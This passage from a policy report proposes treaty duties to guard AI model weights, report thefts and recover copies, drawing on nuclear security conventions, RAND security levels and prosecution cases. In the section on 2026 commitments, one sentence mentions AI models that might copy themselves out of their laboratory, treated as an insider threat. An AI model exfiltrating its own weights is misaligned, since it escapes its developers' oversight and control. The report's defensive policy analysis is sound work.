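Convicting the engineer in State A would not take the model away from the group in State D. The 2005 Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention addresses this problem for nuclear material by requiring states to guard it and to help one another recover it if it is stolen. The duty to guard suits AI laboratories well, but the duty to recover is much harder to adapt because finding one copy of a file does not show that no others remain.

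### What Article 2A requires

Under Article 2A, as the NPT Briefing Book reprints it, each state must run a protection regime for its civilian nuclear material and facilities. The regime must guard against theft and sabotage and provide for a rapid search if material goes missing. The state needs a law on the subject and an authority to enforce it. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles, of which these five matter most for AI laboratories:

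- **Operator responsibility:** the company that holds the licence has the main responsibility for protecting the material.
- **Current threat:** protection must be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat.
- **Graded approach:** the more attractive or dangerous the material, the stricter the protection.
- **Defence in depth:** a thief must have to get past several layers of protection, including technical barriers and checks on staff.
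- **Contingency plans:** companies and authorities must prepare and practise their response to theft or sabotage.

Other principles call for licensing, inspections and effective sanctions, and for a regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose main job is to attract AI investment should not inspect AI laboratories.

The convention takes a graded approach to international transport. Material in the lowest category needs only a storage area with controlled access. The middle category also needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier. For the highest category, the state must restrict access to people whose trustworthiness it has checked, and the guards must be in close contact with armed or other response forces.

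States must apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", so a government could defend weak security by arguing that anything stronger would cost too much. But the qualifier does not apply to the duties to pass a law and appoint an authority, so a state that had done neither would clearly be in breach.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires less than Article 2A of the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Article 8 requires states to "make every effort" to adopt appropriate measures to protect radioactive material, taking account of the IAEA's recommendations, so a state that tried and failed could claim to have complied. It does not require a regulator or list any principles. A treaty on weights should follow Article 2A, because otherwise a government could promise to protect weights without ever inspecting a laboratory.

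### Five security levels for weights

A graded approach needs a set of security levels, and the usual set for AI comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login | Not specified |
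| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on personal devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

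The engineer in the hypothetical case is an insider, so a laboratory's security at SL2 would not be designed to stop the theft. At SL3, the engineer would probably have to use the model through software that does not give access to the file itself, and might need a colleague's approval for anything riskier.

A limit on outgoing data would help even if those controls failed. If hardware held the outgoing rate to 1 megabit per second, the engineer's upload would take about three months instead of a little over two hours:

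8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

Security staff would have far longer to notice a theft. But the limit would also apply to the answers a laboratory sends its customers. If a token takes up about 4 bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, which may be too few for a popular service. RAND's experts disagreed about the limit. Some thought it would be very useful and lose the laboratory little business, while others thought it would be ineffective and harm legitimate use.

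The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. At the highest levels, opinions ranged from believing that SL3 would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. With experts this divided, a state accused of failing to secure its laboratories could easily find one to say that stricter measures were not "reasonable and practicable".

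RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a treaty should not include them in its text. It could instead require each state to set graded levels in national law and leave the details to guidance that experts can revise.

### Commitments and laws in 2026

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that should allow laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and two people would have to authorise critical operations.

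The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough or need the government's help. This matters for a treaty because companies usually cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign state. Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that might copy themselves out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, but the draft contains no measures specific to them.

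Everyday practice may be much weaker. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. The stricter security standard that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover sophisticated insiders, who might include the hypothetical engineer.

Some companies are working on ways to make stolen weights useless. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a scheme by the company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular machines. If it worked, a thief would need approved hardware as well as the file. But OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

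Most of these precautions are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and to follow what they publish. Neither law sets a security level comparable to RAND's.

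*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, comes closer to Article 2A. US agencies and national laboratories would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. If adopted, the proposal would give the United States the graded safeguards and inspections that Article 2A calls for.

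Even a well-guarded laboratory can lose the techniques it uses to build AI. A later RAND report finds these far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival state could use them to train its own model, but a terrorist group usually could not afford to, so guarding the weights remains worthwhile against the group in State D.

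### Recovering something that can be copied

Suppose again that the engineer had stolen plutonium. Article 5 of the amended Physical Protection Convention would require State B to report the theft as soon as possible to the states concerned and, where appropriate, the IAEA. Any party that State B asked would have to help find the material "to the maximum feasible extent" within its national law. Whoever recovered the plutonium would have to return it. The same duties to inform and help apply to a credible threat of theft.

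Article 18 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires a state that seizes radioactive material or a device to make it harmless, hold any nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and take into account the agency's recommendations on protection and safety. When the court proceedings end, or sooner if international law requires it, the state must return what it seized to the owner's country or the country it was stolen from. It then tells the IAEA what it did, and the agency informs the other parties.

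Making a weights file harmless would mean encrypting or deleting it. After the trial, State C should destroy its evidence copies rather than return them.

Even if police shred a drive in front of witnesses, nobody can prove that its owner did not copy the weights first.

A criminal's promise to delete stolen data is unreliable. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that stole data and demanded ransoms. The servers still held data from victims who had paid. The gang was back online within days.

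Leaked weights have proved just as hard to withdraw. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, where one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Someone posted the weights online in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files had already spread.

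Fast action can still limit the number of copies. The most useful step is for State B to warn State C while the file is on only one server, so that State C can cut the server off and seize it. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention already requires states to have contact points that are reachable at all hours. If the engineer has sold a copy but not yet delivered it, the warning could keep the buyer from ever receiving it.

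Takedown requests help when someone posts the weights publicly. Hosting companies could use the fingerprints in the treaty's register to block exact copies, though not altered ones. Removing the weights from popular sites would still make them harder to find, which may stop a casual downloader but probably not a determined group.

State B cannot warn anyone until the laboratory reports the theft. The transfer takes two hours, but existing rules set reporting deadlines long after the copy could be contained. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and counts a theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury.

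The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also saw a weakness here. They ranked improved sharing of information about incidents second in importance, and advance planning for incident response third in cost-effectiveness.

A quick warning about the server need not alert the engineer, because State B could still withhold the engineer's name from State A.

The duties to protect, report and recover might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no published draft:

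> Each State Party shall require anyone who holds protected weights in its territory to guard them according to the current threat and the harm that their theft could cause. An independent authority shall inspect these precautions and penalise serious failures. A holder with reason to believe that someone has copied protected weights without permission shall inform that authority within 24 hours. The State Party shall immediately warn any State where a copy may be, but may withhold a suspect's name to avoid endangering an arrest. A State Party that finds an unauthorised copy shall prevent its use, keep only what legal proceedings require, destroy the rest, and report what it destroyed.

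### Whether prevention matters more than punishment

Nobody can reverse a leak, so drafters might reasonably put all their effort into guarding laboratories. A trial years later does not make the model less dangerous, and a group prepared to kill thousands of people will not fear a charge of receiving stolen data. Foreign intelligence officers have little to fear from prosecution if they stay in their own countries.

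Criminal law has more influence over the people such a group needs, because an engineer has a career to lose, a broker has other clients and a hosting company has a licence. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Good logs and access controls therefore strengthen the criminal law by making it more likely that an insider will be identified.

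The case of the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room shows the two working together. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the company found the recorder on 30 September and added a camera to the room. The FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television where the device had been. Agents arrested him on 9 October. According to a court filing reported in Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026), he had a one-way ticket out of the United States.

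OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, and no court has convicted him. If the accusation is true, the threat of prison did not deter him. But the police could hold him only because secretly recording conversations was already a crime.

The new offences can also help states recover stolen weights and so contain a theft, even if they deter nobody. Police usually need to suspect an offence under their own country's law before they can seize a server. If State C does not punish the possession of stolen weights, its police may have to leave the copy where it is, even if State B asks for help immediately.

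The duty to protect weights would probably save more lives than the criminal offences, because it is the only part of the treaty that can prevent the initial theft. It can't stop stolen weights from being copied again, so police would need the offences to deal with further copying.

### Who would do the IAEA's work

Article 2A leaves each country's protection regime entirely to the state. The IAEA publishes recommendations, helps governments draft laws and trains their officials. If a government invites it, the IAEA also sends a team of experts to review the country's nuclear security. A Mongolian official said the IAEA's legal guidance and technical help made it possible for her country to join the Amendment in April 2025.

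No international body does this for model weights. Several could take on part of the job:

| Candidate | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UNODC | Help states draft the offences and train prosecutors | Expertise in securing AI laboratories |
| Interpol | Pass urgent warnings between police forces | A role in inspecting companies |
| National AI security institutes | Advise on threats and test defences | Independence from their own governments |
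| Private security firms | Audit laboratories and data centres | Independence from the companies that pay them |

A lack of trust is a bigger obstacle to international security reviews than a lack of expertise. A team that reviews a laboratory's defences learns their weaknesses, and the governments with the best experts are often the ones most interested in stealing the weights. The United States and China would be unlikely to invite each other's officials to inspect OpenAI and DeepSeek. The IAEA has the same problem when it reviews security at nuclear sites, which is one reason those reviews are voluntary and confidential.

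An AI body could begin with work that reveals no secrets, such as publishing template laws and security guidance, keeping the list of contact points and running practice exercises. It could also help countries that have no frontier laboratory but host data centres where foreign companies run their models. State C may be one of them, and its police may never have handled a weight file before State B's call. The governments of the leading AI states could continue to inspect their own laboratories, although other countries would then have to trust the results without checking them.

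## Whether states would join such a treaty and enforce it

A state would have to extradite or prosecute a suspect only if it had joined the treaty and passed the necessary law. Governments took more than eight years to negotiate the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and almost eleven to bring the Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention into force, even though they all agreed that terrorists should not have nuclear material. A treaty on model weights would also need the United States and China to agree while they compete over the technology it protects.

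### The dispute over military activities

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention began as a Russian draft, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. Russia argued that the 1980 Physical Protection Convention left serious gaps, particularly in stopping an attack and dealing with its consequences. Russia called its draft the first anti-terrorism treaty designed as a "pre-emptive instrument". By the end of 1998 the UN committee had settled most of the wording.

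Article 4, on military activities, then held up the treaty for about six years. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that excluding armed forces from the treaty would imply that the nuclear powers could lawfully use their weapons. In 2005 negotiators added a paragraph stating that the treaty does not address whether states can legally use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States also withdrew amendments they had proposed.

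The new paragraph allowed each government to keep its own view of nuclear weapons. A treaty on weights would need something similar, because states disagree about peacetime spying and the military use of AI. The following wording is an illustration and comes from no published draft:

> Nothing in this Convention addresses the legality of espionage between States, or of the development or use of AI by their armed forces.

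Under this clause, a spy who stole weights could still be prosecuted, but a government could join the treaty without admitting anything about its own operations. Some governments would still demand a full exemption for their intelligence officers, and granting it would leave many of the most capable thieves outside the treaty's reach.

### The unfinished treaty on terrorism

India proposed a Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism in 1996, and states have been negotiating the text since 2000 without finishing it. The convention was meant to cover all terrorism, so it needed a general definition. States have never agreed on whether that definition should include people fighting a foreign occupation, or how it should treat official armed forces.

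The Nuclear Terrorism Convention avoided this problem by listing acts that involve radioactive material and leaving terrorism undefined. NTI reports that some delegations preferred to focus on the comprehensive convention, because progress on a definition would also help the nuclear one. If the other delegations had agreed to wait for the comprehensive convention, the nuclear one might still not have been adopted.

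A treaty against "AI misuse" could easily stall in the same way, because governments disagree about whether spreading false information, monitoring citizens or distilling a rival's model is misuse. They would disagree less about a treaty that covered only copying listed weights and knowingly supplying a model to weapon-makers.

### How long states took to join

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention needed only 22 parties to enter into force. Bangladesh became the twenty-second in June 2007, a little over two years after the General Assembly adopted the text.

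The Amendment needed two-thirds of the parties to the original Physical Protection Convention. There were 152 of them when Nicaragua accepted the Amendment in April 2016, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force*:

152 × 2/3 ≈ 101.3, so the Amendment needed 102 acceptances

Nicaragua was the 102nd state to accept the Amendment. The number of acceptances required had risen over the years because some states joined the original convention without accepting the Amendment. With 120 parties, 80 acceptances would have been enough.

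A treaty on weights should enter into force after a fixed, low number of ratifications, whichever states they come from. If certain states' ratification were compulsory, any one of them could keep the treaty out of force for everyone. Drafters might still want such a requirement, because the treaty would achieve little if no country with a frontier laboratory joined.

Even governments that support a treaty can be slow to join it. The United States signed the Nuclear Terrorism Convention on 14 September 2005, the day it opened for signature. President Obama sent Congress a bill to implement the convention in April 2011, but Congress did not pass the necessary provisions until June 2015. The United States ratified the convention later that year, ten years after signing, as the hundredth party.

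Public promises seem to help bring states into a treaty. At a 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, 13 countries promised to ratify the convention. Eleven had ratified it by 2019, and NTI records no ratification by the other two, Malaysia and the Philippines. Some of the eleven might have joined anyway, but a summit gives officials a deadline and makes inaction easier to notice.

### Who has joined, and on what terms

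Ecuador became the 127th party to the Nuclear Terrorism Convention in February 2025, according to NTI. The Amendment had 138 parties by March 2026, including Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The table shows the position of the two leading AI powers and of some other states with nuclear weapons or programmes that have caused international concern.

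| State | Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China, Russia, India | Party | Party |
| Pakistan | Not a party | Party |
| Israel | Signed only | Party |
| Egypt | Signed only | Not a party |
| Iran, North Korea | Not a party | Not a party |

Pakistan and Israel may find the Amendment easier to accept because it excludes military material, which the Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers. India, which also has nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has accepted both.

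North Korea's absence would matter more for a treaty on model weights than it does for the nuclear terrorism treaties. Its hackers have stolen large sums in cryptocurrency from companies abroad, so they could plausibly steal a model too. As a non-party, North Korea would have no duty under the treaty to extradite or prosecute hackers on its territory.

States can also join a treaty without accepting all of its rules. Article 23(1) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention lets one party take another to arbitration, and then to the International Court of Justice if they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration. According to the United Nations' treaty list, the parties that have rejected this rule include Algeria, Argentina, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Georgia and India. Algeria insists that every state involved must consent to each case. The United States also rejected the rule when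 it ratified, so the convention gives other parties no way to take China or the United States, the two leading AI powers, to the Court.

Other declarations narrow the duties in the treaty. Canada limits the offence of contributing to a group's crime to acts that further a conspiracy to commit a specific offence. Costa Rica says it cannot try a suspect it does not extradite if its time limit for prosecution has passed. Under a similar declaration, an engineer who copied weights might avoid trial by staying quiet until the time limit ran out. A treaty on weights should set a minimum length for this time limit, because a laboratory may not discover the copying until years later.

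### From treaty duties to prosecutions

A party can formally meet its duty by passing a law that its police never use. The EU and UNODC launched a website in 2021 that collects the laws implementing the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. Such a collection helps governments copy well-drafted laws, but it cannot show whether prosecutors know the offences exist or have the laboratories and training to prove them.

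The IAEA's trafficking database gives a rough idea of prosecutors' potential workload. From 1993 through 2024, states reported about 4,400 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. The agency classified about 350 of them, or 8%, as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Many of the others involved lost sources or contaminated scrap metal. Governments report voluntarily, and the number of unnoticed or unreported thefts is unknown.

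Some nuclear traffickers have gone to prison. In 2010 a Georgian court convicted two Armenians who had tried to sell 18 grams of highly enriched uranium to an undercover agent. A more recent American case shows how a treaty offence can work across several countries.

The US *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material Implementation Act of 1982* added section 831 to the federal criminal code. In 2015 Congress expanded that section to carry out the Convention's Amendment, and made it a crime to move nuclear material into or out of a country without lawful authority.

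Takeshi Ebisawa, a member of Japan's yakuza crime syndicates, was under investigation by the US Drug Enforcement Administration when he offered nuclear material to an undercover agent in early 2020. The agent introduced him to a supposed Iranian general, and Ebisawa offered to supply plutonium that would be "better" and more "powerful" than uranium for a weapons programme, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Nuclear Materials Trafficking Charges Against Japanese Yakuza Leader*. An insurgent leader in Myanmar was to be the seller, and he wanted weapons, including surface-to-air missiles.

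In February 2022 a co-conspirator claimed that the insurgent leader had more than 2,000 kilograms of thorium and more than 100 kilograms of uranium in a compound. About a week later he showed the agent two plastic containers of yellow powder in a hotel room in Thailand. Thai authorities helped seize the samples and passed them to the United States, where a laboratory found uranium, thorium and plutonium in them. The plutonium's isotopic composition was weapons-grade, but the laboratory reported only "detectable quantities".

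Agents arrested Ebisawa in New York that April. Prosecutors first charged him with drug and weapons offences and added the nuclear counts in February 2024. He pleaded guilty to six counts in January 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty To Nuclear Materials Trafficking*. The nuclear trafficking count carried a maximum sentence of 20 years and the conspiracy count a maximum of 10.

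A judge sentenced Ebisawa to 20 years in prison on 4 March 2026 (DEA, *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, 2026). The sentence also covers drug, weapons and money-laundering crimes, including two drug counts that each required at least 10 years, so it is weak evidence of what he would have received for the nuclear offences alone.

The Ebisawa case supports the argument for a transfer offence that does not depend on motive. Congress created a separate crime of nuclear terrorism in 2015, but prosecutors did not charge him with it, even though he thought his buyer was arming Iran. They only had to prove the trafficking, and a laboratory could identify the material.

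An undercover buyer of stolen weights could similarly ask for a small part of the file and compare it with the fingerprints in the treaty's register.

The treaties' extradition rules played little part in Ebisawa's case. American agents drew him into a sting while investigating other crimes and arrested him in the United States. Police in Denmark, Indonesia, Japan and Thailand helped, as they might have in an ordinary drug case. Myanmar is a party to the Amendment, but the material apparently came from an insurgent group that its government did not control.

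Section 831 also covers people with no connection to terrorism or organised crime. Jacob Miller of Massachusetts sold samples of chemical elements through a business called Collect The Periodic Table. In October 2026 he admitted importing nuclear material without lawful authority, according to the US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026). He also pleaded guilty to other offences, including some involving explosives and child sexual abuse material. A judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

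### What a small number of prosecutions can mean

If a treaty on weights produced one prosecution in 20 years, its supporters might say that it had deterred thieves and its critics that nobody used it. The number alone could not settle the matter:

prosecutions = thefts × share detected × share with a suspect in custody × share charged under the treaty offence

Suppose there are 20 thefts in a decade. Laboratories detect a tenth of them, police catch a suspect in half of those cases, and prosecutors use the treaty offence against half the suspects:

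20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 prosecutions per decade

Now suppose that the treaty deters almost everyone. There is one theft, the laboratory detects it, police have an even chance of catching the thief, and prosecutors always use the new offence:

1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 prosecutions per decade

Both cases produce an average of one prosecution every 20 years. Police sometimes seize nuclear material that no owner has reported missing, which is evidence of undetected theft. Stolen weights are harder to find, since a group can use them on its own machines for years.

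A treaty could make its enforcement record easier to interpret by requiring each party to report thefts, investigations and charges every year, including cases brought under other laws. If police identified several thieves but prosecutors charged none of them with the treaty offence, the parties would know the offence was not being used. The treaty might be unnecessary in countries where prosecutors convicted thieves under trade-secret law instead.

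### Whether AI treaty drafts contain crimes

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it defines no crimes for individuals. Researchers have also proposed treaties to halt or limit the training of very powerful models. These proposals would generally require states to track chips, cap training and admit inspectors, but would leave penalties largely to national law.

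The Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention are closer to the nuclear treaties, because they would have states punish individuals, but neither proposal appears to cover model weights. A drafter would have to take the offences from those treaties and the technical definitions from export rules such as the US rule of January 2025.

### What the US-China talks have produced

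The United States and China first presented their 2026 talks as a way to deal with non-state actors. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the aim as keeping such actors from exploiting the models. This aim is wider, because a criminal can exploit a model through an ordinary customer account without stealing anything.

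After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said later discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

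By November the agenda had become more general. Bessent said the two countries would share best practices for testing models before release and keep human judgment "firmly in command", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue at Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen.

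The main result announced after that meeting on 19 November concerned military AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

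Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced anything about stolen weights, extradition or new crimes. The incident channel between them is the most useful result so far for a future treaty, because American officials could use it to warn China that someone had copied a model to a server there.

The channel would need rules before it could do that reliably. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo gave the example of an AI agent breaking into another country's systems, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Theft of model weights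 would be a sensible addition to these examples.

### Shared interest and rivalry

Neither the United States nor China would gain if the group in State D obtained a model that helped it make a biological weapon, because an outbreak could spread to both countries, whichever one developed the model. Both joined the two nuclear treaties despite being military rivals, and neither treaty required them to give up weapons or reveal secrets. A treaty on weights could similarly let China try its own nationals and let the United States keep its models out of foreign courts.

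Talks between the United States and China on AI have some political support in Washington. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor's *Debatable* that the two countries needed a dialogue because they were the two innovators in AI. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted more detail. Their views matter because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty.

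A theft offence would be harder to agree on because it would cover much more than terrorism. Most people who steal AI technology probably want to help a company or a government, as Linwei Ding did when he took Google's files for his start-up in China. China might therefore see the treaty as a promise to protect American companies from Chinese competitors. China might also gain less protection in return, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The United States might want the treaty to cover distillation, which China defends as a normal technique.

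Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Bessent has said the talks are possible only because the United States is ahead, so American support might fade if China caught up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

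Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He still considers the dialogue a useful way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

Rivalry will probably prevent the two countries from agreeing to a general treaty on weight theft in the next few years. It is less likely to stop them from making it a crime to knowingly supply a model to people making biological weapons, because neither government has a commercial interest in protecting those suppliers. They could accept that offence and a duty to warn each other about stolen models while still arguing about theft between companies.

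### Routes to an agreement

Governments could adopt the offences in several ways.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN convention | Five to eight years to negotiate, then years of ratification | Any state that joins | Other states could adopt it without them, but it would achieve little |
| Protocol to the UN cybercrime convention | Its parties cannot consider one until there are 60 of them | Parties to that convention | China has signed the convention, but the United States has not |
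| Protocol to the Budapest Convention | About four years to negotiate, judging by the most recent one | Parties to that convention | The United States is a party, but China is not |
| Security Council resolution | Weeks or months, if the major powers agree | Every UN member at once | Either can veto it |
| Matching national laws | As fast as each legislature acts | Only the states that pass them | Neither can block the others |

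A new UN convention would fit the nuclear model best, because one text could cover the offences, the duty to protect weights and the rules on evidence. China would probably prefer to negotiate at the UN, and Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. But negotiators took five years to produce the UN cybercrime convention, and few states have ratified it so far. By the time a convention on weights entered into force, the models that prompted it would be long out of date.

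A protocol to either cybercrime treaty would save time on extradition and electronic evidence, because both treaties already have rules on them. However, only parties to the main treaty could join its protocol, so at present either choice would leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

The Security Council can act much faster. It adopted Resolution 1373 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the resolution bound every UN member without ratification. A similar resolution could require all states to punish anyone who knowingly supplies an AI model for weapons of mass destruction. Russia, France and the United Kingdom would also have to not veto it.

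Such speed usually follows a disaster and leaves little time for careful definitions. In 2004, when the Security Council was drafting Resolution 1540, some governments objected that its 15 members were making law for everyone else. A government that resents a resolution may do only the minimum to carry it out. The Council would also find it hard to maintain a technical list of protected weights or write detailed rules for extradition.

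Matching national laws are the most practical way to begin. A few countries with frontier laboratories or large data centres could agree on the wording of the theft and supply offences, then each pass them into law. Their existing extradition treaties would often cover these offences, because the conduct would be a crime in both countries, though some older treaties might need amending.

The founding group could also encourage other countries to take part by asking any government that wants advanced chips or a foreign company's data centre to write the treaty's offences into its law and protect any weights stored in its country. This would be a stronger incentive than the nuclear treaties offer, but it would work only while the United States and its allies control supplies that other countries want.

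A treaty can start with a few states and gain more over time. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications to enter into force in 2004, and most of its parties joined later. But China and Russia have stayed out, and Russia promoted the UN cybercrime convention as an alternative. The founding governments should therefore leave distillation out of their draft and show it to China early, even if China does not join at first.
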